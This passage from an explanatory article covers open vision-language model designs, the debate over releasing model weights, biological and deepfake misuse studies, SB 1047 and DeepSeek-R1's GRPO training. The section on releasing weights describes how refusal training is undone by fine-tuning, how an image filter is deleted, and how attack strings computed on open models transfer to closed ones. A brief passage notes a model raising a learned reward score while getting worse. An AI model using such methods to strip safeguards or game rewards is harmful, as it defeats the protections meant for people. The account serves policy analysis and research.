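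$$(R_{i\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{j\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(j-i)\theta}\,k$$

The right-hand side contains only the distance $j-i$, so the calculation works the same way anywhere in a grid of any size. To cover two dimensions, the encoder rotates half the pairs by row and the other half by column.

Qwen2-VL also uses the idea in the language model, where each token has three position numbers, for time, height and width. For words, all three are equal. If ten words, numbered 0 to 9, come before the 1,200-token page, every page token has time 10, a height between 10 and 39 and a width between 10 and 49, and the next word has 50 for all three. The page uses 40 position numbers instead of 1,200, which Wang and colleagues say helps the model handle inputs longer than those in its training. In a video, the time number also rises from frame to frame.

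### Llama's cross-attention layers

Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, released on 25 September 2024 in versions with 11 and 90 billion parameters, instead keeps image tokens separate from the text. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta added a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. In these layers, each text token supplies a query, the image patches supply the keys and values, and the text token draws information from the patches that match its query. Stable Diffusion uses the same mechanism in the opposite direction, to bring information from a caption into an image. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), the 11-billion-parameter version takes a 560 by 560 pixel image, which makes 1,600 patches.

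Meta trained the new layers and the encoder but did not change the language model's weights. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) explains that this preserved all of the model's text abilities, so a company already using Llama 3.1 could swap in the new model without retesting everything else. The LLaVA approach doesn't guarantee this, because its second stage changes the language model. Deitke and colleagues found that Molmo did slightly worse on text-only tests than the language model it was built on, though adding more text to the training mixture could make up for this.

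The cross-attention layers make the model much larger, and would add about 100 billion parameters to the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion. Training also took a lot of computing. Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* model card lists 6 billion image-text pairs and 2.02 million hours on H100 chips for the two sizes together. The smaller one took about 246,000 of those hours, over a thousand times as many as LLaVA-1.5 needed on the slower A100. In its usage policy, Meta withheld the rights to these models from people and companies based in the European Union.

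Outsiders could still examine the model's internals. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) recorded the attention weights in each of Meta's new layers and found that the same few image patches drew most of the attention across these layers. Discarding the other patches saved computation.

### Spoken captions and reused encoders

Many open models of 2024 were trained on captions generated by closed models. Deitke and colleagues argued that these open models were in effect copies of the closed ones, and that researchers still did not know how to build a good open model without relying on a closed one. To train their own model, Molmo, they collected new captions from people.

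People asked to type a long description of a picture tend to mention a few obvious things and stop, and some paste in a chatbot's answer. The team instead had annotators talk about each picture for 60 to 90 seconds. The recordings also proved that a person had done the work. Software transcribed the speech, and a text-only language model tidied up the transcripts. This produced captions for 712,000 pictures, averaging 196 words each, compared with 11 in COCO, a standard older collection. Annotators also marked objects with points, creating 2.3 million question-and-point pairs. Molmo learned to count by pointing to each object in turn, which raised its accuracy on a counting test from 80.2% to 86.3%.

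The team then had GPT-4o caption the same pictures and trained a second model on those captions. The second model averaged 77.5% on the eleven tests, against 76.9% with the spoken human captions, and people slightly preferred its answers. The human captions gave better results only on a measure of caption accuracy. Still, they showed that a strong open model can be trained without captions from a closed one, and they gave other researchers a public dataset to build on.

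Molmo still depended on other developers' models. The best version used Alibaba's Qwen2 as its language model and OpenAI's CLIP as its image encoder, and neither company had published its training data. Replacing CLIP with MetaCLIP, whose data is public, made almost no difference to the scores. Combining MetaCLIP with Ai2's own OLMo gives a model trained entirely on open data.

InternVL 2.5, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several partners, shows how reusing parts can reduce the training a large model needs. Its largest encoder has 5.5 billion parameters, about eight times as many as Qwen2-VL's. Chen and colleagues trained this encoder alongside a language model of 20 billion parameters, then attached it to one of 72 billion with a new connecting layer. The encoder's output was general enough that they didn't need to retrain it. Their largest model trained on about 120 billion tokens at its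 full size, while Qwen2-VL trained on 1.4 trillion.

That comparison makes InternVL look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the 120 billion tokens exclude the work on the encoder. The run with the smaller language model processed another 177 billion tokens before its final stage, and the encoder had already been trained at length before that. Even so, the most expensive model saw a small part of the data. The same paper reports that a few thousand fine-tuning examples with repetitive text, among millions, were enough to send the model into endless loops.

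### What the 2024 scores meant

The table gives results for the largest version of each model, as Deitke and colleagues compiled them in 2024. MMMU contains university-level questions about diagrams, charts and pictures, and DocVQA contains questions about scanned documents.

| Model | MMMU (%) | DocVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B (2023) | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Pixtral 12B | 52.5 | 90.7 |
| Molmo 72B | 54.1 | 93.5 |
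| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 60.3 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 64.5 | 96.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 68.3 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (closed) | 69.1 | 92.8 |

Within a year, open models had gone from failing most questions about documents to matching the best closed models on them, but they still trailed on problems that take more reasoning. InternVL 2.5 closed that gap on the MMMU benchmark in December 2024, when it became the first open model to score above 70%. It scored 70.1% when it wrote out its reasoning and 3.7 points less when it answered directly. Its developers, Chen and colleagues, cautioned that academic tests cover only some of what people use these models for.

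Small differences in this table mean very little. *Pixtral 12B* reports that scores depended heavily on the wording of the question and the software that marked the answer. On ChartQA, a test about charts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 39.6% with a commonly used prompt and 87.6% with one that specified the answer format. The same change lowered the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL's score from 83.4% to 41.2%, largely because it wrote a sentence where the marking software required a bare number. With lenient marking it scored 77.5%, and Pixtral's lead over it fell from 41 points to under 5. On MMMU, this Qwen2-VL is ahead of Pixtral by Alibaba's own figures but behind by Mistral's.

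Molmo's 72-billion-parameter version had the highest average across eleven tests, at 81.2%, ahead of Qwen2-VL at 79.4% and GPT-4o at 78.5%. Its lead depended on two counting tests, for which Ai2 had collected special data. Without them, Qwen2-VL leads with 82.0%, and the other two each average 79.6%. But when about 870 people compared the models' answers directly, their preferences gave Molmo a rating of 1077, almost level with GPT-4o, and Qwen2-VL a rating of 1037, which means Molmo would win about 56% of its comparisons with Qwen2-VL. Judging by these results, several open models were close to one another and to the best closed ones, and the right choice depended on the task.

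### Open vision-language models in late 2026

All five models are now obsolete, and their scores don't show how open and closed models compare today, but their designs have lasted much better. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (October 2026) follows the Qwen series through three generations. Qwen2.5-VL reduced the encoder's computation by restricting attention to local windows, and Qwen3-VL introduced a new encoder and connected it more closely to the language model. Both kept the variable resolution and the merging of patches in two-by-two groups. Qwen3-VL also widened the patches from 14 pixels to 16. *VTCBench* (2025) calculates that this reduces an 896 by 896 picture from 1,024 tokens to 784.

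Both very large and very small models now use LLaVA's arrangement of an encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) uses it in a scientific model with about a trillion parameters. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a Spanish-language model for computer security with fewer than two billion parameters, which a small team trained on two A100s with a frozen encoder that anyone can download. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 share one frozen encoder that accepts only square pictures of 896 by 896 pixels, and the software cuts up a long or detailed picture only when it needs to. Developers have since extended the approach to speech and robots, and in 2025 many researchers began to train such models with reinforcement learning.

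Vision-language models still describe things that are not in the picture, and open weights let outside researchers investigate why. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) compares how attention spreads over the image tokens in LLaVA, Qwen-VL and GLM-4V while each model writes its answer. The method also uses predictions from the middle layers. No closed model's interface gives access to both the attention data and these predictions at every step, as the method requires.

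### How image reading spread through the Hub

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) traces where the Hub's vision-language models came from. The study uses the dataset behind *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. This July 2025 snapshot contains 1.86 million models and about 3 million recorded links between parents and derivatives. Cebrian counted a model as vision-language if its Hub tag named a task that turns images into text, and identified the main language-model families by their names.

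Models that combine text with images or sound were common across the Hub from early on. In the main language-model families, however, they were almost absent through 2023 and most of 2024, then increased sharply, and nearly all of the increase came from models that read images. Families released their first vision-language model between about one month (Gemma) and about 26 months (GLM) after their first text model.

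Almost none of the growth came from fine-tuning text models. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text models, 50 (0.218%) became vision-language models. The rates were 0.104% for merges and 0.133% for quantised versions. The monthly rate for fine-tunes peaked at 0.94% in November 2024, then fell back towards zero. Cebrian also found 1,063 fine-tuned vision-language models with a recorded parent. In 94.5% of cases, that parent could already read images, even though text models had fifteen times as many recorded fine-tunes.

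A text model has no image encoder, and fine-tuning can't add one because it only changes the weights a model already has. Merging and quantisation don't add one either. Someone has to attach an encoder and train the connection, as was done for LLaVA, before ordinary fine-tuning can work with images. Cebrian borrows the term "founder effect" from biology, where a few individuals start a new population and their traits then dominate it.

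Three founding models accounted for 48.9% of the links from one vision-language model to another. Donut, a document-reading model from the Korean company Naver that is older than LLaVA and isn't a chatbot, had 28.2%. A LLaVA-1.6 built on Mistral 7B had 11.3%, and the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had 9.3%. The concentration does not depend on Donut, since without it the top three would still have about 41% of the remaining links. Among the releases of late 2024, the two smaller sizes of Qwen2-VL together had 11.2% and the smaller Llama 3.2 Vision had 2.3%. Pixtral, Molmo and InternVL 2.5 were not in the top fifteen. High scores and open data apparently mattered less than having a version small enough to fine-tune with little compute.

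The pattern suggests that a few compute-intensive releases set off many smaller experiments. Meta spent about 246,000 chip-hours on its smaller model, and anyone could then adapt it with a tiny fraction of that compute. The pattern also means that an improvement in a text model does not reach the image-reading branch until somebody builds a new founding model. LLaVA is a partial exception on compute, because LLaVA-1.5 took only about a day to train, but that was possible only because other developers had already trained the encoder and the language model. Cebrian's data shows which models descend from which, but it does not include training costs or measure how useful any derivative was.

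The records have serious gaps. Uploaders choose the tags, and about a third of the recorded fine-tunes of vision-language models have no image-reading tag. Fine-tuning does not remove the image encoder, so many of these models are probably labelled differently. About 60% of vision-language models list no parent. Some were new, but a third of all models on the Hub had no model card, which is where an uploader would name the parent. The paper's totals also disagree. Its percentages for individual founders imply about 1,480 links, while the text gives 1,005.

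The dataset's most important gap is unrecorded links between vision-language models and the text models inside them. Qwen2-VL contains Qwen2, and Pixtral contains Mistral Nemo. If a developer doesn't record the text model as the parent, the dataset shows the vision-language model as a founder, with no ancestors. The 0.218% measures how often routine fine-tuning adds image reading, and greatly understates how often vision-language models are built from text models. Cebrian expects the rate to rise if attaching an encoder becomes a standard, low-effort step. A snapshot later than July 2025 could test this.

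## 2023–2024: the argument over the risks of releasing weights

The access that let outsiders build ControlNet on Stable Diffusion also let them switch off Stable Diffusion's filter for unwanted images. The LLaMA leak raised the same worry about language models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) recounts that two US senators wrote to Meta about the leak. Over the next eighteen months, researchers, companies and lawmakers argued about whether developers should publish the weights of more capable models.

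### The case against release

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early case against releasing weights. Many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. They used "open-source" for any model whose weights the public can download.

The argument that releasing weights is risky starts from the fact that nobody can recall them. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it or take the model offline, and every user gets the change at once. If the weights are public, the company can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old one. Licence terms don't help much, since someone planning serious harm is unlikely to follow them.

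Users can also remove safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs, and users could remove Stable Diffusion's filter by deleting one line of code. Developers build others into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training. Fine-tuning can also add dangerous abilities, though Seger and colleagues thought this was harder because it takes a suitable dataset as well as computing power and skill.

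Having the weights of one model can help people attack another. Researchers used Vicuna and Llama 2 to compute strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.

The third premise is that the developer cannot monitor what people do with the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check prompts, inspect the data customers upload for fine-tuning, and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer.

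If all three premises hold, a dangerous ability stays available to everyone once a developer publishes a model that has it. Seger and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 had reached that point, and they said open release had so far done much more good than harm. But they expected some models in the near future to be too risky to release, at least at first, and suggested releasing those in stages or giving researchers and auditors deeper access without publishing the weights.

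They also explained why the usual defence of open-source software might not apply to AI models. When strangers find a bug in ordinary software, someone can usually fix it quickly and most users install the fix. Flaws in an AI model take longer to find and often have no clean fix, and a flaw in a base model passes to its derivatives.

### The case for release

Kapoor and colleagues included people from Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and several universities. They accepted that developers cannot recall weights and have little ability to monitor their use. They noted, though, that many people run open-weight models through hosting companies, which could do some of the monitoring. They also thought the benefits were substantial.

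Outside researchers, auditors and journalists can examine a released model directly, and they have often found problems that developers missed. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. They can also do work that a closed model's safeguards would block, such as simulating online behavior, including abuse.

Releasing weights also lets people other than the developer decide what a model may say, whereas the developer of a closed model decides for everyone who uses it. Release spreads money more widely too, because companies can compete without paying to train a model from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at cloud prices in early 2024. They also worried that thousands of products depending on one model could all fail in the same way, much as most computers shared the security flaws that researchers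 found in their processors.

They qualified most of these points. Some research needs the training data as well as the weights. Developers of open-weight models usually don't see how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve. Cheaper models don't make chip manufacturing less concentrated. Few people had measured the economic benefits.

Supporters have different motives. In Lambert's account, Meta and some investors have a commercial motive, because a company gains when a product that complements its own becomes cheap. Lambert and Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, care more about scientific progress. Others object to a few companies controlling such a powerful technology.

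The same disagreement continued in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such models can stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, called this overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* takes a middle position, that how open a model is should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be.

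Hardly anyone disputes the first three premises. People disagree mainly about how dangerous a given model is compared with what people can already get, and about whether supervised access could replace releasing the weights. Supervised access would work fairly well for an auditor with a fixed list of tests, but it would have worked badly for the hobbyists of 2022 because nobody had planned for what they built.

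### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. They set out six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, laws or controls on dangerous materials.
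4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, compared with web search, older software or closed models.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list. Only one, on AI-generated child abuse imagery, covered every step. They stressed that an incomplete study could still be right, but it didn't by itself show that open-weight models had made anything worse.

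Under the fourth step, information that is already on Wikipedia does not count as a new danger. It also means not assuming that closed models are safe, because people get round their safeguards too, and some companies sell fine-tuning that can weaken those safeguards.

By its own account, the framework cannot determine whether a model should be released. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of, and cannot make developers and websites cooperate.

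### Biological weapons

In an alarming early study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, including the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, had hackathon participants try to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. Participants typed openly malicious requests into Llama 2 and into a version that the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing. The ordinary version mostly refused, while the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would enable more people to acquire such weapons, however well the developer had safeguarded the models.

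The study was good evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but weak evidence about added risk, because nobody tried the same task with only a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues pointed this out, and added that the study left out defences such as controls on buying the raw materials.

Two studies in January 2024 compared people working with and without a language model. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan attacks. RAND reported that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points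 higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

These results were only partly reassuring. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that OpenAI's result would have been significant without a statistical correction. OpenAI also gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, which may be one reason it found more of an effect than RAND did.

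Official assessments changed in 2025. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI concluded in April that its models were approaching its "high risk" level, and Anthropic reported in May that Claude Opus 4 had raised people's performance on relevant tasks by a factor of 2.53. Several companies released models with stronger safeguards that year because tests, in the words of AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. This is weaker than evidence that the models do help novices, but companies had not said it about 2023 models.

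Two experiments published in February 2026 suggest different conclusions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They answered hard questions and designed procedures on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts who had no AI on three of four tests. About 90% reported little trouble getting sensitive information from the models.

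*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus without instructions from staff. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. With just nine successes, the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

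The smaller steps were more informative. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were useful for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Some experts think laboratory skill is less of a barrier than this suggests. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that biology takes hands-on knowledge that can't be written down. Their counterexample is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the international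 report still finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk. But the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that frontier developers and government AI institutes now treat an AI-enabled biological attack as credible.

Both 2026 experiments used mainly closed models, so neither measured how much releasing weights adds to the risk. The laboratory trial came closer, because the companies' safety filters were off, as they would be on a downloaded model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, by mid-2026 people could download models about as capable as the mid-2025 ones used in the trial. The evidence for a marginal risk is therefore stronger than in 2024, although it mostly concerns planning and knowledge rather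 than finished weapons.

### Sexual images made without consent

Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people as early as 2024. People had already been making such images with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older software to make more than 100,000 such pictures of women. Open image generators then made it possible to fine-tune a model on one particular person. Once someone shares the resulting file, others can make as many pictures of that person as they like without any skill.

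*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. They had 14,908,183 downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four fifths were LoRA files. Some uploaders reported training a model on as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

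These counts are of models that depict real people, and not all of them are for sexual images. Only 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude". The tags probably understate how many were, since Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had reason to avoid explicit tags. Of the hundred most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

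Hawkins and colleagues also checked by hand 15,349 derivatives of two model families, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux.

| Base model and website | Derivatives checked | Made to depict a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14%) |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

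The difference between the two websites suggests that hosting rules matter, though the sites also attract different users. Hugging Face prohibited content that showed people without their consent, but apparently relied on complaints to enforce this. Civitai restricted the sample pictures shown with a model but did not clearly prohibit the model itself. It was stricter about content involving children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models meant to depict real children.

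Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

In autumn 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online and gets it removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month. It examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. According to figures from January 2026, it recorded 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The charity found that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where no company could detect them. Its totals don't separate open-weight from closed models, and they depend partly on where its analysts look.

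Closed products have failed here too. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple had threatened to remove the chatbot Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. Grok's owner could change the product for every user, but nobody can do that with Stable Diffusion, which runs on an ordinary laptop.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that stopping the spread of the base models was no longer feasible, but that websites and police could act against the specialised models and the pictures. Lawmakers have mostly taken the same approach. Britain's Online Safety Act made it a crime to share such images, and a 2025 law made it a crime to create them. In February 2025 the British government also proposed making it illegal to possess AI tools designed to produce child abuse images. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images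 without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. These measures can be enforced against careless uploaders and large websites, but they do little to stop people who make pictures at home and share them in private groups.

### When small increments add up

The framework has a weakness when releases follow one another quickly. Suppose each new open-weight model raises someone's chance of succeeding at a dangerous task by 10%, compared with the best tool already available. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little. After ten releases, the chance is

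$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

times what it was at the start. The baseline moves up with every release, so no single comparison shows the total.

Developers do reason this way. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model was still less capable than the company's closed model o3, and that it added at most slightly to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. This was a reasonable argument for releasing gpt-oss, but the next developer could then include gpt-oss in the baseline for its own comparison.

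Something similar happened with image models. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of new Flux LoRA files there depicted real people. Anyone could already make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, so a quick comparison might have found little added risk, but Flux's better quality and convenience were enough to increase the number of people making them.

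The framework can meet this objection because it allows comparisons with other baselines, including hypothetical ones. Assessors could compare each model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as 2022, as well as with today's. A developer deciding whether to publish one model needs the comparison with today's tools, which shows how much risk that model adds, because withholding it won't remove the models already available. The fixed-date comparison is more useful to a government deciding whether to limit releases in general, since it shows how much risk has accumulated since that date.

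That total also depends on defences. If companies that sell synthetic DNA get better at screening orders, the same series of models may cause much less harm than the calculation suggests. But a released model can become more dangerous as people fine-tune it or connect it to new tools, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison at release is not enough and recommends specifying in advance what should trigger a new one.

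Releasing a model's weights can add risk even if an equally capable closed model already helps with the same dangerous task. The closed model's owner could still fix it later, but after the release, that fix would no longer solve the problem.

### The NTIA report and SB 1047

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Department of Commerce to report on models with widely available weights. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The agency used the marginal-risk approach and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks by collecting evidence and testing models, and to be ready to act if the evidence changed.

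This was sensible given the studies available at the time, but waiting is risky because released weights cannot be recalled. If the first clear sign of danger comes from a model that is already public, restrictions can only affect later models. Monitoring therefore works best if it includes tests of closed models, which usually reach a dangerous ability first.

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have done more. It would have applied to models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage. If someone else fine-tuned the model for less than $10 million, the original developer would have remained responsible for the result.

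Critics said this would discourage companies from releasing weights, because a developer cannot control what strangers do with them. Kapoor and colleagues had argued that such rules in general were hard or even impossible for open developers to meet. An early version of the bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, which they cannot do with copies on other people's computers. Legislators later limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled. Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared it would harm open research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, supported it.

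The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. The image generators support part of that objection. At the cloud price that Kapoor and colleagues used for Llama 2, a month on Stable Diffusion's 4,000 chips would cost about $5 million, so SB 1047 would not have covered the open-weight model with the clearest record of harm. The bill targeted a different danger, though, from models that hardly anyone had yet built. California tried again with a narrower law the following year.

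## 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and the wave of replications

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had offered a similar model, o1, since the previous autumn, but kept its weights and training method private. DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained how it was trained. Other groups were running small versions of the experiment within days, and R1 is the best-documented case of an open release speeding up research. But much of the early follow-up work proved less reliable than it looked, largely because so many groups used the same base models.

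### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released two large models, R1-Zero and R1, under the MIT licence. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, its own mixture-of-experts model, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Few people could run models that large, but DeepSeek also released six smaller ones with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made these by distillation, fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions written by an intermediate version of R1. The rest covered writing, translation and general questions.

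The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the training. *Nature* published a revised version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). DeepSeek published samples of its training data, but not the full data or the training code, so R1 is open-weight rather than open-source.

R1-Zero was the more surprising experiment. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step. It gave V3-Base problems in maths, programming and logic, and rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. On AIME 2024, an American maths competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question 16 times and only its most common answer counted.

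The answers also grew longer during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and "wait" itself spiked after about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek presented this as behaviour the model developed by itself, but two details help explain it. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The company also acknowledged that V3-Base was trained on web pages containing many worked solutions, including answers by OpenAI's models, so the base model had probably seen this style of reasoning before.

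R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions and then used reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples and ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Fine-tuning on the readable solutions lowered performance at first. AIME accuracy was 59.0% after that stage, 74.0% after the first round of reinforcement learning, and 79.8% in the finished model. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1 on reasoning tasks.

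All this took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek valued that time at $294,000. The figure excludes the cost of training V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, but anyone repeating the work could avoid that cost by downloading the model's weights.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the model's code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the usual name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", to Tülu 3, a training recipe that Ai2 and its partners published in 2024.

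DeepSeek preferred simple checks to a second neural network that scores the reasoning, because a model can learn to raise its scores without getting better. The company saw this in its own tests with a network that scored helpfulness, where the scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to one question and gives each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an answer measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

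$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, and the square root of that, 0.433, is the standard deviation. The right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that divides the squared distances by three instead of four gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

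Training raises the probability of every token in a right answer and lowers the probability of every token in a wrong one, in proportion to the answer's advantage. Right answers count for more when they are rare. With 16 attempts per question, the number DeepSeek used, a single right answer has an advantage of 3.87. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

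Because a large update can ruin a model, GRPO also limits how far each one can go. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the answer, or of a token in it, under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The training software maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, a token in a right answer stops gaining once it is 20% more likely than before. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first round, which is hardly a limit at all, because it found that a tight one held back learning. A small extra penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

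The older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, usually about as big as the model, to predict how much reward an answer will get. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning, and R1 showed how much the method could achieve with a strong base model and very simple rewards.

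### The replications

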